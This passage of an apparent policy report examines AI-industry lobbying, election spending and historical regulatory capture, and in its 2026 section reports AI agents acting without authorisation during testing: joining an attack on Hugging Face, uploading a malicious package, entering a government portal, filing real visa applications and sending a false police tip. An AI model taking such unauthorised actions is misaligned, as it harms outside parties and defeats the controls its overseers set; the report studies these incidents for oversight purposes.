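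The 2024 report also breaks down the pairings by whom the lobbyists approached. In 2023, more than 3,300 pairings involved lobbying the Senate, 1,117 the White House, 574 the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI's parent agency, and 298 the FTC. The White House figure almost tripled between the first quarter and the last, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The lobbyists therefore concentrated on the people who write mandates and budgets, not the staff who carry them out. If lobbying has weakened an oversight body, the evidence is more likely to be in Congress or the White House than in the body itself.

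### What the companies spend

AI developers still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is rising faster.

| Company | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Usually over $3 million |
| Microsoft | At least $2 million | $2.69 million | At least $2 million |
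| Nvidia | At most $2 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Most of the figures for the first half of the year come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Those for the third quarter come mainly from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The approximate figures are based on UA.News's description of what Google and Microsoft normally spend.

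*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, put spending by Google's parent company at $5.3 million in the second quarter. Analysts get different totals from the same disclosures. The Project On Government Oversight put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Growth rates are only reliable when calculated from one analyst's figures.

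Anthropic's spending on lobbying has grown more slowly than its sales. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. In the first half of 2026, it spent almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. Its quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September, and it now spends about one dollar on federal lobbying for every $8,000 it takes in. These figures would fit George Stigler's guess that political influence gets cheaper relative to an industry's size. A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic's executives prefer to speak to officials themselves.

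By Issue One's count, the six companies in the table spent almost $19 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice what Congress gives CAISI in a year. Much of the lobbying money went on other subjects, such as children's safety online, tax and patents.

Amba Kak, who heads the AI Now Institute and advised the FTC under Biden, thinks the industry's political spending has been effective. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, she accepts that the industry clearly lost its fight in Congress to block state AI laws, but she attributes the federal government's preference for soft, unenforceable rules to lobbying. However, she does not identify a decision that lobbying changed, and the Trump administration favoured light regulation before the record quarters of 2026.

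Government action can also lead to lobbying. In early 2026, Anthropic's filings listed supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the main issues in its dispute with the Pentagon. Its lobbying spending reached a new record in the quarter when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models, and another the next quarter. Because a company in trouble with the government has a reason to hire lobbyists, a simple comparison could show more lobbying alongside harsher treatment, even if each lobbyist made the treatment slightly milder. The bank studies faced a similar problem.

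Some gifts appear in neither lobbying filings nor super PAC accounts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to *The United States* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power. SOMO mentions these gifts alongside Public Citizen's finding that the administration had halted or withdrawn a third of investigations into technology companies, but it does not trace any dropped investigation to a gift. Two of the donors still faced FTC action. The agency pursued its competition case against Meta until a judge dismissed it in November 2025, and it has since demanded documents from OpenAI about safety incidents.

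### The crypto industry's example

The AI industry copied its election strategy from cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $100 million on the 2024 races for Congress. About $40 million of that was spent against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who then chaired the Senate banking committee and who lost his race. Fairshake's main donors were the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which later also financed the AI industry's largest super PAC.

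The Securities and Exchange Commission's later decisions made Fairshake look like a very good investment. The SEC had sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange. It dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, and later abandoned cases against several other crypto companies. The agency said it wanted to reform its approach to the industry and was not judging the merits of the Coinbase case. It kept its legal powers but stopped using many of them against the companies that had paid for the campaign.

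This is one of the clearest recent cases of an American regulator retreating from a fast-growing industry, but the link to Fairshake is weaker than the timing suggests. The president chooses the SEC's members, and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. Trump had promised during the campaign to dismiss the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. Two Republican commissioners had objected to the crypto cases for years, and they became the majority when Gensler and another Democrat left. They would probably have dropped many of the cases even without Fairshake.

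Crypto companies may have influenced Trump's promise in other ways, such as direct donations and meetings. Fairshake's victories may also have discouraged members of Congress from objecting to the SEC's retreat. Both possibilities are hard to test because members of Congress do not have to explain their silence.

### Two rival funds in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the AI industry's equivalent of Fairshake, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports light federal regulation and opposes separate state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an affiliated organisation, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state ones. Meta set up two super PACs and promised tens of millions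 of dollars for candidates in state elections, spending that national totals can easily miss.

Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Its funders include Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others worried about AI safety. The AI industry was therefore funding both sides of the argument. David Sacks and other critics say Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors, but at least some of the largest companies were not trying to weaken oversight with their election money.

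| Network | Reported spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit published these figures when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, and Public First's spending is self-reported. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had a higher success rate than Public First (85 percent of its candidates were elected, compared with 59 percent), but it supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI.

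Suppose, as an invented example, that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. On average, 42 of the 48 will win even if the group's money has no effect. If another group backs 17 candidates who each have an even chance, eight or nine will win on average. Ten wins would be slightly better, but could easily be luck. A fairer test would compare each result with what forecasters expected before the group started spending.

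Spending on a safe seat may still make the winner more willing to take a donor's call, but it does not guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds as governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of its help, called for federal "guardrails".

Leading the Future's most famous success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The result could mean that attacks are more effective than praise, or that neither side's money mattered much, but one race is too little evidence to tell.

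The attack on Bores was also meant to warn other legislators, and a win rate would not count any who decided not to sponsor an AI bill because of what happened to him. But the campaign also caused a backlash. OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, stopped giving. In November, voters elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House. Both had written major state AI laws and had Public First's support.

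Other results that month suggest that money had limited effect against public opinion. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though the state is strongly Republican. Fairshake spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown again, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. This time he won, although the industry spent considerably more against him than in 2024. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

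AI was not the main reason for these defeats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. A super PAC that backed Republicans in close races was likely to do badly whatever its views on technology. Spending may also have been more effective at defeating a proposal than at electing a candidate. Opponents of a proposed California tax on billionaires outspent its supporters by 250 to one, and the measure appeared to have failed.

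Blocking a law in Congress is much easier than passing one, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out soon after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Even after a disappointing election, the industry may therefore have enough allies to stop new federal powers, though probably not enough to remove those the states already have.

### What policy experts have described

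Interviews can reveal kinds of influence that companies don't have to report. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews in which it came up |
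|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Lobbying records cover only part of the second channel. James Kwak described cultural capture through status among bank supervisors, and information management resembles the way the company keeps its secret in Laffont and Tirole's model.

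The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. Two more interviews could have closed the gap between agenda-setting and advocacy. The researchers chose people who knew the field, so their accounts are better informed, but people who study AI policy may also be unusually alert to industry influence. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office, so they cannot explain the changes at CAISI since 2025. They are useful for deciding where to look for influence, but they do not link any particular weakening of oversight to a company.

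In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that techniques such as testing a model's abilities or training it to behave well can also serve to keep regulators away. A company can present its own tests as proof that it is dealing with a problem, and officials may then settle for voluntary standards that the industry controls. Something similar happened on 29 September 2026, when executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Infobae reported.

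Useful safety work and public relations can look the same from outside, and one piece of work can be both. Voluntary practices can also lead to binding law. For example, frontier developers published safety frameworks by choice before California required them. Showing that the White House agreement weakened oversight would require finding a binding rule that the administration gave up in exchange.

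### Comments to regulators

Federal agencies usually invite public comments before writing a rule. Wendy Wagner warned that companies could use this stage to bury an agency in technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments on AI do this. They collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 consultations at ten federal agencies, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

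Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to be more likely than others to cite their own work, because of earlier findings about public health, but they were not. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

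This is good evidence that individual companies are not overwhelming agencies with references. It is weaker evidence about information in general, because a developer's most valuable information, such as its internal test results, may need no citation. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave the detailed legal argument to them. The study also left out consultations that led to no government response, so its sample would not include a proposal that companies had persuaded an agency to abandon.

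Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to agencies, but not how the agencies used it. In other industries, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues have found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules than others. A similar study of AI would need many final rules on AI, and the federal government has written very few.

### People who change sides

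Several people have moved between AI developers and the bodies that test or supervise them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had agreed to test. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, joined the institute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. In Britain, Matt Clifford advised the prime minister on AI before taking a lobbying job at Anthropic.

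There is no evidence that any of these moves involved a favour. Collin Burns's case shows the opposite danger, since he lost the director's job at CAISI within days because of his past at Anthropic. The group is too small for a study like the one of 10,000 patent examiners, but if testing institutes recorded who tested each model, researchers could later compare the findings of people who joined a developer with those of colleagues who did not.

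Some of the clearest examples are in energy regulation. Richard Glick used to chair the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the electricity markets that data centres depend on. According to Tanglis and O'Grady, his consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition in discussions at PJM, the organisation that runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 states. OpenAI and Anthropic are members of the coalition. Such work does not appear in lobbying filings because PJM is not part of the government, and it concerns power supplies rather than the safety of AI models.

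### The best-documented changes

Election spending coincided most closely with a decision about oversight in the case of New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025, while the bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, Leading the Future announced a campaign costing millions of dollars against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Hochul signed the bill the next month, but only after legislators had agreed to remove its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The industry had publicly sought changes in this direction. But the campaign may not have caused the change. It targeted Bores rather than Hochul, and Trump had signed his order against state AI laws days before she signed the bill. Hochul may also have believed that New York's rules should match California's.

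The strongest example is Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models, which changed after David Sacks's concerns reportedly reached the president. The draft gave the government 90 days of early access, and the signed version gave it 30, closer to the 14 that some in the industry had wanted, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The example is strong because the preference is known, the person who reportedly raised concerns is named, and the text changed within 12 days.

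Even in this example, no public evidence shows that a company asked Sacks to intervene, and he had argued for light regulation throughout his time in government. BGR sells its knowledge of Washington to clients, so it has a reason to sound well informed. The signed order still offered the government more early access than it had before, so the industry may have limited a gain in oversight rather than caused a loss.

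The missing evidence would be in emails, call records and earlier drafts. The House committee that investigated Boeing needed 600,000 pages of such records to work out who had known about MCAS. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their committees can then demand similar records from the AI companies.

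## Whether accidents restore oversight, and for how long

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Deepwater Horizon spill and the 737 MAX crashes, the US government strengthened oversight of each industry within about two years. Parts of these reforms were later undone, sometimes while the industry was growing fast again. AI developers had a series of accidents in 2026, and by early December the US government had responded mostly with voluntary measures.

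### Separating promotion from safety

The most common reform is to stop making the same body responsible for both regulating an industry's safety and promoting the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission had promoted nuclear power since the 1950s while also licensing reactors. In 1974, Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Energy Department. No reactor accident forced this change. It followed years of complaints that the old commission neglected safety, and an oil shortage that made politicians want more energy research.

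Many of the staff moved to the NRC along with the work and kept some of their habits. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Five years after the split, the NRC had a clear mandate but was not yet fully acting on it.

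Congress made a smaller reform to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after a crash in 1996. In May of that year, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators partly blamed the FAA for supervising the airline poorly and for not requiring fire-suppression equipment in the type of cargo hold where the fire started. That October, Congress removed "promoting" civil aviation from the FAA's duties but kept "encouraging and developing" it. Nine years later, the FAA set up the programme that let Boeing manage its own authorised representatives.

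The Interior Department began breaking up the Minerals Management Service a month after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. By October 2011, one office collected the government's oil income, another leased the seabed and a third inspected the rigs. The department also made companies adopt the safety management programmes that had been voluntary for 19 years. It tightened the rules on blowout preventers and well design in 2016. The first Trump administration loosened some of those rules in 2019, but kept the three offices separate.

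Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, parliament appointed an independent commission. The commission reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the power companies had captured their regulator. Parliament had passed the law replacing the agency about two weeks earlier, so the published report cannot have caused the reform, though the commission's public hearings may have helped.

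The new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September. In principle, its staff may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority has stayed fairly strict. In November 2024, it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But in 2023 parliament moved the 60-year limit on a reactor's life out of the safety law and let owners exclude from the limit any years when a reactor stood idle for reasons such as safety reviews. One of the authority's five commissioners had voted against the accompanying plan for inspecting old reactors.

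### New rules for aircraft and banks

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software like MCAS. The FAA itself approves each authorised representative and assigns them a contact on its staff, which restores the direct link that Boeing's engineers had lost. Supervisors who put improper pressure on representatives can face fines.

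The Act also required a modern cockpit alerting system in any airliner certified after December 2022. Two new versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss that date, and Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if every version had the same alerts. Congress exempted the two versions but required two smaller safety improvements in return. Boeing's argument was reasonable, but the episode shows how soon after a disaster a manufacturer can win an exception.

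In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA limited Boeing's production of the MAX to 38 a month, a much firmer response than its lenient settlement in 2015. In autumn 2025, it raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that declare individual planes safe to fly. The FAA said Boeing had improved, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the FAA eased its restrictions for that reason or because attention had faded, since either would lead to the same decision.

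The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dealt with two weaknesses that the crisis inquiry had found. It put most private derivatives under federal supervision, and it abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had attracted banks looking for a lenient supervisor. It also required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets.

### Eight years of stricter bank supervision

In May 2018, Congress raised that $50 billion threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of them. Supporters said the original rules treated medium-sized banks like Wall Street giants. The change drew votes from both parties, including 33 House Democrats. Greg Becker, who ran Silicon Valley Bank, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015.

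Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and grew with them. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, mainly blamed the bank's managers but was also unusually critical of the Federal Reserve itself. It found that supervisors had been slow to recognise the bank's problems and to make it fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect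 more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff also shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

The review estimated that under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it was required to hold in December 2022. That would have given supervisors a clear reason to intervene three months before the run, but it probably would not have let the bank survive losing about a quarter of its deposits in a day. Even without the old rules, supervisors could have seen that rising interest rates hurt a bank full of long-term bonds. Barr favoured stricter rules, so he had a stake in the argument. His predecessor, Randal Quarles, who had overseen the loosening, denied that it had caused the failure.

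So the 2018 law is a good example of a reform being reversed, but it is less certain that the law caused a new disaster. The next attempt at reform made little progress. In July 2023, regulators proposed that large banks hold considerably more capital to absorb losses. The banks campaigned against it, Barr offered to halve the increase in September 2024, and regulators never adopted either version. In late 2025, his successor, Michelle Bowman, announced plans to cut the Federal Reserve Board's supervisory staff by about 30 percent. The government had protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, so few voters had a personal reason to demand reform.

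### A nuclear regulator told to hurry

The NRC kept its separate safety mandate for much longer. In July 2024, 50 years after the split, Congress told it to take more account of the benefits of nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2, ordered the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy. It also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and set deadlines for some licences. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new mission statement that describes its work as "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

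An NRC reviewer who wants more time for a safety question now has to weigh that against a duty to be efficient. This is at most a partial return to a dual mandate, since the NRC does not fund reactors or earn money when companies build them.

Supporters of the Act had several motives, including supplying electricity to data centres, reducing carbon emissions and competing with Russian and Chinese reactor builders. Two months after the Act became law, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor had shut down in 2019, and its owner planned to restart it.

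President Trump went further in May 2025 with *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an executive order that names AI among the industries nuclear energy could power. It told the NRC to:

- decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, with a cap on the hourly fees it can charge, so that it loses income if it takes too long;
- rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026;
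- reconsider its assumption that even a very small dose of radiation carries some risk;
- reorganise and reduce its staff, although teams that handle licences could grow.

Another order that day encouraged the use of reactors at Energy Department sites to power AI data centres. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said he was given no reason.

There is a serious case that the NRC had been too slow. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design in January 2017 and received final certification six years later, after spending about $500 million. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which makes slow reviews more expensive for them and gives the agency little reason to hurry. Delay can also kill people, because coal and gas power stations may run for longer when a reactor opens late, and their pollution causes heart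 and lung disease. As with drug approvals, the people harmed by a delay are harder to identify than those harmed by an unsafe product.

But the NRC was not the main reason the United States built so few reactors. It licensed 14 large ones between 2012 and 2018, but by 2026 companies had finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Developers cancelled or shelved most of the others because natural gas was cheap or construction had become too expensive. Faster licensing would have helped NuScale but changed little for reactors that already had licences.

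Whether the new approach weakens oversight depends on what staff leave out. In December 2025, the NRC finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. If staff saved that time by dropping duplicate paperwork, the public lost no protection, but it did lose some if they had to stop with safety questions unanswered. The study of drug approvals near a deadline gives a reason to worry, but too few reactors have gone through the faster process to show any effect on safety. Hanson's dismissal is harder to defend as a way to save time, because it shows the remaining commissioners that they may lose their jobs if they displease the president.

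The nuclear case also shows that the AI boom can affect bodies that do not oversee AI. The 2024 election alone does not explain this case, because both parties had voted for the ADVANCE Act months earlier.

### How long the repairs lasted

| What came before | Repair | A later loosening | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the Atomic Energy Commission | Separate nuclear regulator, 1974 | ADVANCE Act, 2024 | 50 |
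| ValuJet crash | FAA's duty to promote aviation removed, 1996 | Wider delegation, 2005 | 9 |
| Financial crisis | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Higher threshold for strict supervision, 2018 | 8 |
| Deepwater Horizon | Stricter rules for wells, 2016 | Some rules relaxed, 2019 | 3 |
| Fukushima meltdowns | New Japanese regulator, 2012 | Longer lives for reactors, 2023 | 11 |
| 737 MAX crashes | Aircraft certification law, 2020 | Exemption for two models, 2022 | 2 |

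These intervals should not be averaged, because the exemption for two aircraft models was minor compared with the changes in bank supervision, and almost any set of rules gets looser somewhere eventually. The separate agencies seem to have lasted better than detailed rules, which fits Anthony Downs's observation that organisations founded during a period of alarm usually outlive the alarm. Abolishing an agency takes a public fight, whereas officials can relax a testing requirement without many people noticing.

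### Rogue agents in 2026

According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation during training or testing. About half affected somebody outside the company. The article's author put the true number at over 80, but he helps run a security firm, Mitiga, and did not publish enough detail for others to check his count.

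The most serious known case was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part. In other cases, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for the Medicare health scheme.

Some of the incidents began with ordinary human error. TechRadar reports that Anthropic mainly blamed the software around its models and the way staff had run the tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner led to machines being connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

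Another Anthropic model had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

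Companies often took months to notice or report incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May. The government learned about the visa applications from Anthropic. As with Boeing before the crashes, officials depended on the company to recognise and report problems.

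None of the disclosed cases is known to have killed or injured anyone. In that respect they were much more like near misses than like the ValuJet crash or Fukushima, and history gives less reason to expect a new law after a near miss.

### The official response

Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary early access to some models came before the public knew about the incidents, so some of the recovery in oversight had already begun. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration was redoing work it had dismantled in its first year, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

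| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | White House accord on controls and audits | No |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | No |
| By 9 October | The force tells companies to report incidents at once | Worded as an order, but with no new law behind it |
| 13 October | Justice Department memo creates a task force on AI | No new duties |
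| 14 October | FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, they must answer |
| 15 October | The force adopts its charter and commissions a report | No |
| 16 October | Federal guidance on incidents in training and testing | No |
| 3 December | Companies accept target dates for the accord | No |

The FTC could issue binding demands because it already had the power to do so. The EU also relied on an existing law, passed in 2024, when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. No one in the US federal government had gained new power over AI developers by early December. California passed binding audit rules in September, but legislators had been working on those bills since 2025.

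*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord between Trump and six companies as voluntary. Each company is to control and monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards among themselves.

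Letting AI companies choose their own auditors resembles the delegation that Congress tightened after the 737 MAX crashes, but with less government involvement, since the FAA must approve the people who check Boeing's work. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises, according to ABC News.

The accord became more specific in December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder for them to judge how good the auditor is.

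A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to keep them consistent with what they tell regulators. For example, a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might face a deception case. The accord therefore has some force, but only if a regulator discovers the violation and decides to act.

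### A task force with 120 days

The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

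Trump directed the force both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. This is close to a dual mandate, an arrangement that governments usually break up after a disaster. The conflict may matter less than it did at the Minerals Management Service because the force mostly coordinates and advises, but its recommendations could shape any permanent body that follows.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's 120-day term began with the adoption of its charter on 15 October. The term would therefore end on 12 February 2027. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the White House could extend the term or move the work elsewhere. At its first meeting, the force discussed no new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers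 on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of AI models. A short deadline suits a fast-changing technology, but a temporary body is easy to let lapse once public attention moves on.

The Justice Department's task force mainly deals with people who misuse AI. It can also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Little of this work concerns developers who lose control of their own models.

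### Learning from near misses

CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the guidance of 16 October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and so undermines the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Near misses have a separate category.

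Companies should keep logs that an agent cannot alter, look for the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Hoefer argues that a growing body of reports would show which safeguards fail repeatedly. But the definition mostly excludes cases where an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions. The guidance is also meant for organisations that train or test agents, so it offers little to a hospital or website that an agent breaks into.

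The incidents were only part of the reason for the guidance. ExecutiveGov reports that the AI Action Plan called for work on AI incidents in July 2025, and that a workshop took place in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes further plans to revise the government's general guide to cyber incidents. The accidents may have sped up this work or made it more specific, but some version of it would probably have appeared anyway.

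Aviation offers a precedent for reporting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had nearly crashed after the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The government then set up a system in which pilots could report such mistakes confidentially. NASA has run it since 1976 so that people do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them.

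The Super Intelligence Force has taken almost the opposite approach, warning companies that late reports and a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system. Threats may work for break-ins that a victim is likely to discover, but they are less likely to work for near misses that only the developer knows about, because a frank report could help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Hoefer raises this problem and cites work by GovAI, a research organisation, on how to encourage early and candid reports.

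### What the public wanted

Americans supported AI safety rules well before the incidents. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In an August 2024 Pew survey, 58 percent of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

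In late September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cited a poll in which 79 percent of Americans thought AI safety more important than having frontier models, almost the same as Gallup's 80 percent. The comparison is rough because the article does not name the pollster or give the exact question, but it shows no sign that the incidents increased support for safety.

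Another apparent rise in concern about AI may partly reflect differences between the polls. In May 2025, 31 percent of adults told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said it will harm society more than it will help, according to NDTV Profit. But 57 percent of Gallup's respondents chose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. If NBC offered only two answers, many people with that view would have had to pick a side. The exit poll also surveyed voters rather than all adults, and asked about the future.

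The incidents may have affected how much people cared about AI more than which rules they wanted. In a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's election spending. That is a prediction by someone who favours regulation, and the new Congress has not yet voted on anything.

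### Why 2026 is a weak test

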